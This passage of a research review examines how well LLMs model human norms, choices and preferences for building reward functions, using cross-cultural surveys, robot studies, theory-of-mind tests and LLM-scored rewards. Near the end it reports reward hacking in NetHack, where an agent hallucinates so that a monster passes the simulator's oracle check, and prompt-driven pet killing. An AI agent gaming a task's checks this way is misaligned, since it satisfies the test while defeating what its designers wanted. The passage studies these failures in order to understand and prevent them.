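The models underestimated the differences between societies by more than half, and they were poor at identifying which societies are stricter about a given behaviour. GPT-5 beat nearly everyone in the American study, but in this study it beat only 55 per cent of respondents in the average society and 5 per cent in the society where it did worst. The scenarios and rating scale also differed between the two studies, so geography can't explain the whole drop. Eriksson and colleagues warn against ranking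 the models by these figures, because the models ran with different reasoning settings.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in behaviour they find vulgar. Reporting bias would produce this pattern, since travellers mention that couples don't kiss in public somewhere, but not how people there feel about newspapers. The explanation is tentative because the survey covered only 15 behaviours. If it is right, models could do well or badly on driving, because people complain at length about foreign drivers but have less reason to describe the ordinary overtaking that a reward function has to score.

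Prompts in the local language helped somewhat but didn't eliminate the gap. Algeria and Saudi Arabia could be compared cleanly because both had used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, the answers most resembled the models' portrayal of the United States in three cases and of Australia in the fourth, and they were not especially close to what Americans had said in the survey. A designer who leaves the country out of a prompt therefore gets a model's stereotype of an English-speaking country.

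According to UMass (2026), GPT-4o estimated moral concerns more accurately for Western nations. In the survey of everyday norms, the models' errors were also smaller for richer, more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues controlled for how typical each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied. Rich countries' norms may simply be easier to guess, without the models having any special knowledge of them.

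### Judging what robots do

All of these tests concern people's behaviour, but a reward function usually scores a machine's. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2024) repeated three studies of how people judge robots, with LLMs in place of the participants. The best model tested was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are dated, but the ways it failed are still instructive.

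One study compared GPT-4's ratings with those of people who had watched 16 videos, many showing a robot getting into difficulty, for example by knocking a box off a table. The people rated six possible responses, including an apology, an explanation, a request for help and carrying on without comment. GPT-4 rated the same responses after reading a sentence describing each video, and its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.82 with people's. The correlation was similar, at 0.83, for ratings of how desirable, intentional and surprising various acts were, such as a robot nurse bringing a sick boy a present. GPT-4 scored nearly the same on reworded descriptions, so it had probably not memorised the published results.

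But GPT-4 was too generous. On a scale from 1 to 5, its ratings were 1.8 points too high for responses in which the robot stated what was happening or what it would do next. The correlations don't show this because Wachowiak and colleagues calculated them separately for each response, across all the situations. A robot has to choose among responses in one situation. Suppose people rate a request for help 3 and a running commentary 2. If the model rates the request correctly but adds 1.8 to the commentary, the robot will comment when it should ask for help. A reward built on these ratings could produce a very chatty robot, even though every correlation looked good.

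The third study looked at acts that people judge differently depending on whether a human or a robot performs them. GPT-4 largely failed to reproduce these differences. It tended to give the human and the robot the same score, and its correlation with the differences in people's ratings was 0.64 for how intentional an act seemed but only 0.20 for how desirable it was. When Wachowiak and colleagues told GPT-4 to think step by step, its results in all three studies got slightly worse. They suggest that such judgements rest more on intuition than on logic.

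More recent evidence confirms that people hold machines to a somewhat different standard. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) uses the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give another. Participants considered the same division most appropriate whether a person or an LLM acting for a person chose it, but they rated the LLM's choices as less appropriate overall. Residents might likewise want a human driver and a self-driving car to pass a cyclist in the same way, yet be less forgiving of the car's mistakes. A model that had learned only what people think of human drivers would miss this difference.

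Video was harder for GPT-4 than text. Wachowiak and colleagues gave its vision version about eight frames from each clip and a transcript of what people said. It described only half of the situations correctly, and its average correlation with people's ratings fell to 0.57. In one clip, a robot drove between two people who were talking and forced them to step back. The clip's written description mentions this, but the vision model missed it. It also mistook a picture of an empty box for a successful grasp. These figures date from February 2024 and don't measure how well current models see. But they show that a model can be good at judging what is rude and still fail to notice that something rude has happened. Tests that describe every scenario in words can't detect this problem, because whoever wrote the description has already picked out what matters.

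### From a norm score to a reward

A good norm score suggests that a model can sort familiar behaviour into better and worse roughly as the people in the sample would. A reward function also depends on the exact numbers, because training adds them up. In the 90-society test, all four models rated behaviour as less acceptable than people did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. If a model's rating is off by the same amount c at every step, a run of T steps gets the wrong return:

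G′ = G + cT

When all runs are equally long, a constant error in the ratings doesn't change which policy is best. But a car that waits behind a cyclist takes longer to arrive. With GPT-5.4's average error of −0.64 per step, ten extra steps of waiting would deduct 6.4 points that no resident intended, so the reward would favour hurrying. Correlation doesn't detect this error, because it stays the same when every rating shifts by a constant.

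The average also hides disagreement. If half the residents love a cautious car and half hate being stuck behind it, its average rating may equal that of a car everyone finds tolerable. A designer would want to treat these cases differently, but could not rely on an LLM to tell them apart, because Nguyen's models were poor at judging how far people agree, with correlations of 0.43 at best.

A score reflects the norms of the people who answered the survey. Nguyen's participants were American online workers with an average age of 44. Strimling's were also American, but balanced by gender, age, politics and education. The 90-society survey was much broader, but on average 70 per cent of each sample were students. A designer could prompt a model for a narrower group, but when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students, its estimates changed without becoming noticeably more accurate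 for students. No sample represented the people a particular machine would affect. The car's designer would need to hear from the town's cyclists, whose views could differ sharply from those of people who only drive.

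## How well models predict what people do and what one person wants

Many drivers agree that cyclists need room but still squeeze past them when running late, so a model that knows the norm may be wrong about what people do. It may also be wrong about what a particular passenger wants, such as one who gets carsick and would rather arrive five minutes late than take bends quickly. The designer of a self-driving car's reward function can need both kinds of knowledge, because the car has to anticipate other road users and suit its passenger. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone is compatible with every reward function, so anyone inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour also has to know how people's actions depart from what they want.

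### Predicting choices between gambles

Psychologists often study decisions with gambles because they can set the odds and prizes exactly. For example, they might offer someone either $5 for certain or a 50 per cent chance of $10. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes x, each multiplied by its probability p:

EV = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

Both options here have an expected value of $5. When the values differ, the classic rational choice is the option with the higher value, but people depart from it in regular ways. They gamble on small chances of a gain and avoid risk when a gain is likely. They do the opposite with losses, avoiding small chances of a loss but gambling to escape a likely one.

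Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked LLMs to predict people's choices in 9,831 such problems. At least 15 people had answered each one. The models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from spring 2024 or earlier. Some predicted the choices both immediately and after reasoning step by step:

| Model | Match with people's choices, immediate | Match with people's choices, step by step | Match with highest expected value, immediate | Match with highest expected value, step by step |
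|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

The figures are correlations. Reasoning made the predictions somewhat more accurate but far more rational. With reasoning, the models predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the highest expected value, but people's real choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that option. Without reasoning, GPT-4 Turbo seemed to expect rational choices in some cases and to ignore the probabilities in others. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict the choices of monkeys instead, its predictions became less rational and closer to people's real choices.

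Liu and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that the training text is partly responsible, because editing removes mistakes and fallacies from books and articles. That would be another kind of reporting bias, in which bad decisions appear less often in text than in life.

### Inferring what someone wants

The same researchers also ran the task in reverse, using an experiment in which one person watches another choose between groups of sweets. If the chooser takes a single red sweet instead of a blue and a green one together, she probably likes red a lot, but if the red sweet was the only thing on offer, her choice reveals little. The models compared 47 such choices in pairs, judging which was stronger evidence that she liked a given sweet. In another version, electric shocks replaced the sweets.

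With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking of the choices correlated with people's ranking at 0.97 for sweets and 0.87 for shocks. For sweets, both rankings also correlated strongly with that of a formula that assumes a rational chooser, at 0.95 for GPT-4o and 0.98 for people. So both GPT-4o and people interpret other people's choices as if they were rational, even though people's actual choices are erratic.

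This supports Armstrong's proposal that LLMs can supply the assumptions we use to interpret one another. If a designer wants to know what residents would conclude from a driver's behaviour, GPT-4o might be a good stand-in for them. But this also makes mistakes about the driver herself harder to catch. A resident who checks the model's conclusion will probably find it reasonable, because she would have drawn it too. Agreement between a model and human raters is therefore weak evidence that either is right about the person they are judging.

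The parallel is incomplete because Liu and colleagues never asked people to predict others' choices between the same gambles. They cite an earlier finding that people underestimate how much risk influences others, whether it attracts or deters them. That finding is consistent with the parallel, but sweets and gambles are also very different from traffic.

Models can also make a cruder mistake, inferring that people like an option they may have chosen for another reason. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), ChatGPT-4o read that people had chosen 28 units of one currency, Tenits, over 26 of another, Tanas. It concluded in every run that people preferred Tenits, although the larger number was enough to explain the choice. When the LLMs in the study then made their own decisions, they favoured the currency that people had chosen, though less strongly when this meant giving up more. Similarly,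 a model might notice that a driver always takes the ring road and infer that she likes ring roads, when she only wants to get home quickly. A reward based on that inference would favour the ring road even when roadworks made it slower.

### From a wrong assumption to a wrong reward

A small example shows how much the assumption of rationality can matter. Psychologists usually model an observer as someone who expects people to choose better options more often, and who works backwards from the choice. If U is what each option is worth to a driver behind a cyclist, the probability that she squeezes past is:

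P(pass) = exp(U_pass) / (exp(U_pass) + exp(U_wait))

Suppose waiting is worth 0 points, and squeezing past saves time worth 1 point but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a collision. A careless driver counts a collision as −500 points and a careful one as −5,000. Passing is then worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the careless driver and 1 − 5 = −4 to the careful one. But drivers may underestimate the danger. If both believe the chance is 1 in 10,000, passing seems worth 0.95 to the careless driver and 0.5 to the careful one.

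| Driver | Chance of passing if she knows the risk | Chance of passing if she underestimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless | 62% | 72% |
| Careful | 2% | 62% |

An observer who considers the two types equally likely now sees a driver squeeze past. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is careful is:

P(careful | pass) = P(pass | careful) / (P(pass | careful) + P(pass | careless))

The answer is about 3 per cent if the observer assumes she knows the risk, but about 46 per cent if the observer knows she underestimates it. In the second case, her overtaking is therefore almost no evidence of how much she cares.

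The difference changes what a car should do on her behalf. The car has the correct estimate of the risk, so passing is worth 0.5 points if she is careless and −4 if she is careful. Averaged over the observer's beliefs, passing is worth about 0.4 points under the assumption of rationality and about −1.6 without it. A car designed with that assumption therefore passes, and a car designed without it waits. If the driver is careful, the car that passes is repeating her mistake rather than doing what she wants, and more recordings of her overtaking would only make its designer more confident that she is careless.

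### Imitating human weaknesses

One remedy would be to have the LLM generate the mistakes too. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*, Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 play characters in four well-known situations where people act irrationally. They then trained small policies to imitate its answers, without using a reward function for the character.

In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of $10, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. An agent rewarded in dollars learns to accept any offer. GPT-4, told only to play a human called Jerry, rejected very low offers, and the players settled on $8 for the proposer and $2 for Jerry. When told that Jerry cared a lot about fairness, GPT-4 held out for a roughly even split. Real people often refuse less than $3, so GPT-4 was more willing than they are to accept a low offer when the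 prompt didn't mention fairness.

GPT-4 also reproduced people's habit of chasing losses. After losing $5, it always took a second bet that it had only a 40 per cent chance of winning. After winning $5, it took a second bet with a 60 per cent chance of winning only half the time. When the odds were 80 to 20, it behaved rationally after both losses and wins.

The third situation was a famous experiment in which a child can have one treat now or two later. GPT-4's simulated two-year-old took the treat at once and its five-year-old waited, which roughly matches how self-control develops. But the prompt described a wait of two hours. When the wait was 15 minutes, as in the original experiment, GPT-4 was more inclined to wait. Coletta and colleagues wonder whether children's preferences have changed in 50 years. Either way, a designer who didn't already know how children behave would have no reason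 to choose one prompt over the other.

In the final scenario, a student has four days to write a report and must miss a film on the day she writes it. The films get better each day, so the penalty for missing one rises from 1 point to 2, 4 and then 7. An agent trained on these penalties writes the report on the first day. GPT-4 predicted that students with poor grades would put the report off, as people do.

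Psychologists explain procrastination by supposing that people discount everything after today by a factor β. With β = 0.4, the student compares a cost of 1 today with 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 tomorrow, and postpones. She postpones again the next day, when she compares 2 with 1.6, and the day after that, when she compares 4 with 2.8, so she writes on the last day and misses the best film. An observer who assumes that she weighs all four days equally would conclude that she cared about that film least, when in fact she cared about it most.

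These results are encouraging, but GPT-4 gave only ten answers to each question, and its training data probably included descriptions of the original experiments. Coletta and colleagues reply that memorised behaviour is still human behaviour, which is fair if the goal is only to reproduce it. They also admit that it's unclear whether the answers are reliable in unfamiliar situations, which is where a designer would most need them.

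More recent work finds that how closely models' decisions resemble people's depends on the task and the model. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) report that larger and more advanced models respond more like humans in tasks about preferences, but often rationally in tasks about beliefs. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models*, found that models were highly rational overall, especially larger ones, and varied less from one another than people do. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), Gemini took fewer risks than people did, while Claude and DeepSeek took more. These studies measured the models' own decisions, so they don't directly test whether a model can predict people's. But a designer who uses an LLM to stand in for a person could get overly cautious or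 reckless decisions, depending on the supplier.

A model whose choices look human may make them for different reasons than people do. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people and LLMs in tasks where they learned from experience which option was better. Their overall choices were similar, but the LLMs reacted much more to the most recent outcomes. Such a model could match how drivers behave on average but mispredict what they do just after a near miss.

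A designer also cannot use one correction for human error in every situation. According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), people departed from expected value when the experimenters stated the odds, but came much closer to it when the odds were implicit. A correction that fits one way of presenting a choice could therefore be too strong for another.

### Training on human choices

Researchers can also train a model on records of what people chose. *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice* (2024) cites a finding that, without such training, the internal representations of LLaMA, an early model from Meta, predicted choices between gambles poorly. According to Liu and colleagues, an LLM trained on such records predicted these choices about as well as simpler machine-learning models do. Binz and colleagues extended this approach in 2025 with Centaur,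 an LLM fine-tuned on people's choices in a wide range of psychology experiments.

Critics of Centaur dispute whether predicting people's choices is enough to explain how they think. A reward designer doesn't need that explanation, but she does need to know where the predictions come from. If an LLM predicts people well only after it has been given records of their choices, its accuracy comes from those records rather than from common sense learned from text, and the records might not cover her task.

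The arithmetic study strengthens this doubt. The researchers trained a language model on calculations of expected value instead of human writing. The model's representations predicted human choices best when probabilities and amounts appeared in the calculations as often as they do in real life. Good predictions about gambles may therefore require little knowledge of people.

### Using what one knows about others

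People also act on their beliefs, which may be false. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested whether LLMs can take this into account, using 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the till. LLMs wrote the stories, and three human checkers had to approve each one.

Every story comes with three questions. Does Mary know about the mould? Will she pay or report it? If she pays, was that reasonable? Since she can't see into the can, she doesn't know, will pay, and acts reasonably. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The results, which now include GPT-5, show a large gap between the questions:

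| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Scores far below 50 per cent can't come from guessing. The models evidently judged Mary by what they had read in the story, not by what she could know. GPT-4o made the same mistake about a man who sees his neighbour Emily carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even when reasoning step by step, it predicted that he would keep his distance and call animal control, because helping her would put him in danger.

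Some models judged behaviour better when Gu and colleagues put the model's own answer about what the person knew into the next prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 24.9 to 84.1 per cent, but GPT-4o's reached only 42.2 per cent. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state hardly changed the judgements, and step-by-step reasoning left all three models they tried below 40 per cent.

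*DialToM* (2026) notes that results on RecToM, another recent benchmark, show a similar gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour. More reasoning may not close this gap. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-preview, did best in Gu's test, but a third, o1, scored only 32.5 per cent on the judgement question. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models generally did no better than comparable non-reasoning models on questions about mental states, and that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did worse with more reasoning effort.

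The judgement question is the closest of the three to what a reward needs. Suppose a record of a drive mentions a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and a designer asks an LLM whether the car approached sensibly. The LLM may correctly say that the car could not have detected the pedestrian and still give the car a low score for not stopping. Training on such scores could produce a car that stops beside every parked van. The designer could first ask what the car could detect and include the answer in the prompt that asks for the judgement, but she would have to check that this works for her model.

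### What one person wants

Some preferences are too personal to infer from general knowledge. In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) studied where people want a robot to put things away. One person keeps shirts in a drawer and another keeps them on a shelf.

The method in "TidyBot" asks the user for a few examples of where things go. She might say that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while black and dark purple shirts go in the closet. An LLM (text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3) summarises this as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet, then applies the rule to new objects, such as a beige shirt. It chose the correct place for 91.2 per cent of new objects across 96 written scenarios, and a real robot using the method put away 85.0 per cent of objects correctly.

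Without the examples, the LLM could not infer that this user sorts by colour, or which colour goes where. But the examples never mention beige, so the LLM has to rely on its prior to classify beige as a light colour.

The test makes that extension fairly easy. Every drawer, shelf or other place came with two examples of what belonged there, so the model never had to guess the purpose of a place the user hadn't mentioned. In 86 of the 96 scenarios, object category was one of the sorting criteria. Categories such as shirts and socks are well covered in text, but a user who sorts clothes by which ones still fit her would need to give a different kind of example. One advantage of the method is that the user can read and correct the rule.

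*Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) relies more on the prior to discover preferences that a robot's user has not mentioned. For example, a user might guide a robot to a bin, going straight over a shirt on the floor but around a drill. The instruction to throw away a can doesn't explain the difference. The system gives GPT-4 the instruction and a description of both scenes, and asks which hidden preference could have changed the behaviour. GPT-4 might answer that the user wants to avoid electronics.

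GPT-4 is told only that the user's behaviour changed, not what she did. It uses its prior to suggest possible reasons and assigns each a probability, and the robot adopts the most likely one as the user's preference. The demonstrations still train the robot's movements, but the preference determines which objects matter. In one trial, a four-legged Spot robot avoided a laptop after training only with a drill.

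Peng and colleagues tested a simulated robot on nine preferences that most people share, such as keeping food away from a hot stove. The robot tended to do better with GPT-4's guesses than without them, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four preferences. Each preference had only five test scenes, so smaller gains could easily have gone undetected.

For personal preferences, the system can ask the user. It measures how widely GPT-4 has spread its probabilities over the possible preferences θ, using their entropy:

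H = −Σ P(θ) log P(θ)

If H is above 1, the robot asks. Using natural logarithms, H is 1.10 for three equally likely explanations, so the robot would ask, and 0.39 for explanations with probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent, so it would not. GPT-4 was less certain about things like a user's favourite food than about hot stoves. In a study with 12 people, robots that received the user's own description did better than robots that relied on GPT-4's best guess. GPT-4's prior helped the robot detect that information was missing, and the user then supplied it.

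This works only if the model is uncertain when it should be. Suppose the user avoided the drill because it belonged to her late father. GPT-4 might be 90 per cent sure that she avoids electronics, the more common reason, so the robot would never ask her. It would then avoid her laptop but walk over her father's hat. ChatGPT-4o's answers about Tenits show how consistently a model can give a wrong explanation.

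Another approach is to have an LLM play the person. Researchers call the model a digital twin when they give it someone's survey answers and ask it to answer new questions as she would. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews the wider literature on models that act as, or on behalf of, particular people. Giving a model a character can improve its match with the person in simple tasks. But models don't play their characters consistently, especially those with uncommon preferences, and may fall back on stereotypes. Reusens and colleagues also warn that LLMs tend to reproduce the average patterns in their training data.

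Developers can limit how much the prior has to supply by training on the person's own choices, though a separate model for everyone would be expensive. One cheaper method that they describe, LoRe, represents each person's reward function as a weighted mixture of a few shared ones:

r_person = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_k r_k

For the car, r₁ might reward speed, r₂ gentle braking and r₃ distance from cyclists. A few choices by the carsick passenger could show that her weight on r₂ is high. But they could not reveal a wish that none of the shared functions represents, such as to avoid the street where she once had an accident.

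A digital twin can also score well while capturing little about the individual. If 80 per cent of passengers prefer the faster route, a twin that always chooses it will be 80 per cent accurate, even though it is wrong about every passenger who prefers the slower one. A designer can test how much a person's answers improve the twin's predictions by comparing it with a model that wasn't given those answers, and by checking the results separately for passengers who prefer the slower route.

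## Using a model to score an agent's behaviour

The most direct way to turn an LLM's knowledge of people into a reward is to use its judgement of each episode as the reward. The car's designer then doesn't have to write a formula for considerate driving, because the LLM only has to recognise it.

### From a description to a number

Kwon and colleagues introduced this method with text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. In one of their tasks, an agent called Alice negotiates with a partner called Bob over some books, hats and balls, which are worth different numbers of points to each of them. Suppose that a user wants Alice to be stubborn. After every negotiation, a program puts together a prompt with four parts:

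- ρ₁ describes the task.
- ρ₂ describes the user's aim, either in a phrase or through a few examples, each with a yes or no.
- ρ₃ describes the negotiation that has just ended. A small program called a parser translates it from the simulator's data into text.
- ρ₄ asks whether Alice's behaviour fits the aim.

A second parser, g, looks for "Yes" or "No" in the LLM's answer and converts it to 1 or 0:

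r = g(LLM(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + ρ₄))

This number is Alice's reward, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can use it. If the answer contains neither word, training skips the episode. The user writes ρ₂ once, before training, and only ρ₃ changes afterwards.

The researchers wrote the parsers by hand for each task, so the designer still has to do some of the work. The LLM can't judge anything the parser leaves out.

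### Three games

To test the method, Kwon and colleagues defined the right answers with an exact rule for each aim. They then checked how often the LLM's rewards matched the rule (labelling accuracy) and how often the trained agent's behaviour did (agent accuracy).

In the first task, the ultimatum game, the agent accepted or refused a share of the money. Each imaginary user refused offers of less than 30 per cent, less than 60 per cent, less than $10, less than $100, or anything except an equal split. With ten examples, GPT-3 labelled offers about as well as a small neural network trained on them. With one example and a short explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, while the network, which couldn't use the explanation, got worse. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy dropped by an average of 31.67 per cent, and agent accuracy by 28.8 per cent.

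Suppose the example is a user who refuses $8 out of $40. That refusal fits all five rules, so the model can't use common sense to identify which one she has in mind, and she has to state it.

In the second task, GPT-3 received the name of an aim but no examples. Two players each choose one of two actions, which gives four possible outcomes. In the game of Chicken, the payoffs are (2, 2), (1, 3), (3, 1) and (0, 0). Depending on the aim, GPT-3 had to pick the outcomes with the greatest total welfare, with equal payoffs, with the best result for the worse-off player (Rawlsian fairness), or where neither player could do better without the other doing worse (Pareto-optimality).

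Naming the aim raised labelling accuracy by an average of 48 percentage points over a prompt that only asked which options the players should select. When the researchers shuffled which payoffs went with which actions, the gain fell to 36 points, although shuffling doesn't make a game harder to solve. Kwon and colleagues suspect that the standard versions were in GPT-3's training data, so part of its success was probably recall. Its answers also varied so much in form that the researchers had to interpret them by hand.

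Agents trained on these labels always reached a correct outcome for total welfare and equality, and did so 75 per cent of the time for the other two aims. On average, the agents were correct 88 per cent of the time and the labels 61 per cent. The labels scored lower because Kwon and colleagues counted a label as wrong if it included any incorrect outcome, while an agent has to learn only one correct outcome.

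The negotiation between Alice and Bob was the third and longest task. Alice counted as versatile if she never repeated a proposal, stubborn if she kept repeating one, competitive if she got more points than Bob, and a pushover if she got fewer. GPT-3's prompt included three example negotiations for each style, with explanations but without the rule that defined the style. Agents trained on GPT-3's answers were 80 per cent accurate on average, 46 percentage points better than agents trained on a neural network's labels and 4 percentage points worse than agents trained on the true rule. The network would have needed hundreds more examples to label as accurately as GPT-3.

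Labelling accuracy can be a misleading guide to how useful a reward is. For the versatile style, the network matched GPT-3's labelling accuracy by answering "no" 96 per cent of the time, since about 70 per cent of the negotiations weren't versatile. But an agent learns little when the answer is almost always "no", and agents trained with the network did much worse than those trained with GPT-3. GPT-2, which is much smaller than GPT-3, labelled negotiations better than the network by 24 per cent on average, yet its agents were slightly less accurate than the network's.

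Kwon and colleagues ran a pilot study with ten people and no fixed rules. Each person chose a style, such as polite or ambitious, picked three example negotiations and explained why each did or didn't fit. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no reversed. Participants then rated how well each agent matched their style on a scale from 1 to 5, giving the first an average of 3.72 and the second 1.56.

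### How much the games reveal about common sense

These results show that an LLM can apply a user's criterion to a record of behaviour after very few examples. They are weaker evidence that it can fill in what the user leaves unsaid. For the main test, the researchers wrote versatility as a one-line formula, although it was supposed to be hard to write as one. Their rules also omit things that most users would take for granted. In Chicken, an agent that leaves both players with nothing satisfies the rule for equality, although few people who ask for equality would want that.

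GPT-3's accuracy also depended a good deal on what the user wrote in the prompt. When Kwon and colleagues varied the prompt for the stubborn style, labelling accuracy fell from 97 per cent to 91 with synonyms such as "obstinate", to 93 with other example negotiations, and to 79 with different explanations or none.

The pilot study comes closest to a test of unstated knowledge, because people judged the result by their own standards. But it compared the agent with one trained to do the opposite of what the person asked, which is easy to outperform. A comparison with a hand-written reward, or with an LLM that saw the examples but not the name of the style, would have shown more clearly what the LLM's prior contributed.

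### Comparing events in NetHack

When a task is long and hard, an agent learns little from a score that only records success or failure at the end of each episode. An agent early in training that fails a thousand times gets a thousand zeros, even if some attempts were nearly right. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of methods for long tasks, notes that an LLM's direct scores may reliably detect success but are often too coarse to show how good one state is relative to others. It describes another approach, in which the LLM compares pairs of states and a second model turns many such comparisons into a graded reward.

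In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to NetHack, a video game in which the player explores a randomly generated dungeon full of monsters. Between 10 and 20 per cent of its screens carry a short message, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from games played by agents of varying skill and formed 500,000 pairs. They asked Llama 2, a 2023 model from Meta, to choose the message in each pair that was the better sign of progress, or to answer that neither was.

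They then trained a reward model, a small neural network that gives each message m a score r(m). The scores should predict Llama 2's choices through a formula of the same form as the one for the driver who might squeeze past a cyclist:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If an opening door scores 2 and a wall of solid stone scores 0, the formula predicts that Llama 2 will prefer the door 88 per cent of the time. When Llama 2 had no preference, training moved the two scores closer together.

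Before giving the scores to an agent, Klissarov and colleagues set every score below the median to zero, to remove noise, and divided the rest by the cube of the number of times the message had appeared in that episode. Finding a second hidden door therefore earns an eighth as much as finding the first, and finding a third earns a twenty-seventh. Without this division, the agent got stuck endlessly seeking armour and weapons. Llama 2 sensibly favoured picking these up, but the simulator didn't let the agent use them.

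An agent trained only on the resulting reward got a higher game score than an agent trained on the score, and an agent trained on both did better still. The score-trained agent rushed down the dungeon, where each new level brings harder monsters. Llama 2's reward encouraged the agent to fight, gain experience and stay alive. Singh's penalty for thirst similarly helped an agent whose fitness depended only on hunger. Llama 2's reward also credited the agent for steps that usually lead to progress, such as opening a door, before that progress came. A version that gave every message the same reward was not competitive, so Llama 2's preferences mattered.

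Most of this is knowledge of a game, which players have described at length online. The standard prompt also included instructions for Llama 2 to favour killing monsters, collecting gold and going downstairs. Without these hints the agent performed noticeably worse, but still well. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) includes the same hints in its NetHack prompt.

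The treatment of pets has more to do with common sense about people. The player starts with a kitten or a little dog, and the game gives points for killing it, but most human players would spare it unless the game forced them. The agent trained on the score killed its pet 99.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33.4 per cent, with large variation, for the agent trained on Llama 2's reward. The reward model had scored messages about kicking the kitten among the very lowest, but the cut at the median turned those scores into zeros. The agent therefore received no penalty for them, which may be one reason why it still killed so many pets.

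Users could steer the agent by changing the prompt. Instructions to prefer gold, descending or combat led to 106 per cent more gold, 17 per cent more descents and 150 per cent more kills, respectively, than a prompt with no such preference. But the reward for combat also favoured attacking the little dog. A person told to "engage in combat, for instance by killing monsters" would be unlikely to think this included the dog, and under the standard prompt Llama 2's judgements had discouraged harming pets. The combat instruction overrode those judgements because it did not exclude pets.

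### Misalignment by composition

The hardest task was to reach the oracle, a character who lives deep in the dungeon. The simulator gives 50 points for doing so, and agents trained on those points alone never got there. With Llama 2's reward added, the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes, even though it almost never left the first level.

The agent learned to complete the task by hallucinating. It survived for thousands of steps until it met a yellow mould, which it killed and ate. Eating the corpse causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other characters. The agent then approached a monster without attacking and waited for it to look like the oracle. The simulator marked the task complete because it checked only whether a character that looked like the oracle was nearby.

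Klissarov and colleagues call it *misalignment by composition* when two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour separately lead to unwanted behaviour when an agent maximises their sum. Here the simulator's reward was already faulty, and agents trained on it alone behaved acceptably only because they lacked the skill to exploit it. Adding Llama 2's reward gave them that skill. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that earlier algorithms tested in the same simulator had not found the trick either.

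Testing each part of a reward separately is therefore not enough. A designer might test the car's waypoint term on a clumsy car, test the LLM's judgement without that term, approve both, and still be surprised by the combination.

The wording of the prompt also mattered in a way nobody could have predicted by reading it. Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt that meant almost the same but used "message" instead of "description" and asked Llama 2 to comment on its uncertainty. An agent trained with that version went down the dungeon to look for the real oracle. When the aim was a high score, the two prompts led to similar results. The researchers also fixed the simulator's check to count success only when the agent was not hallucinating, and their agent could still complete the task, though less often.

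Later work has extended the method. *MaestroMotif* (2024) trains rewards for separate skills in a similar way, and *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024) collects the LLM's judgements while the agent is training. The second paper also trains agents on the LLM's reward alone, to see more clearly which behaviour that reward encourages. This check is useful, but it can't reveal failures that arise only when two rewards are combined.

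### Moral scores

Many games reward behaviour that people would condemn, which makes them a convenient test of whether a language model can restrain an agent. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika et al., 2021) used 25 text adventures from the 1980s. Over six months, a team read more than 400,000 lines of the games' code, marked every morally relevant event and rated its severity from 1 to 3. In expert play, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral.

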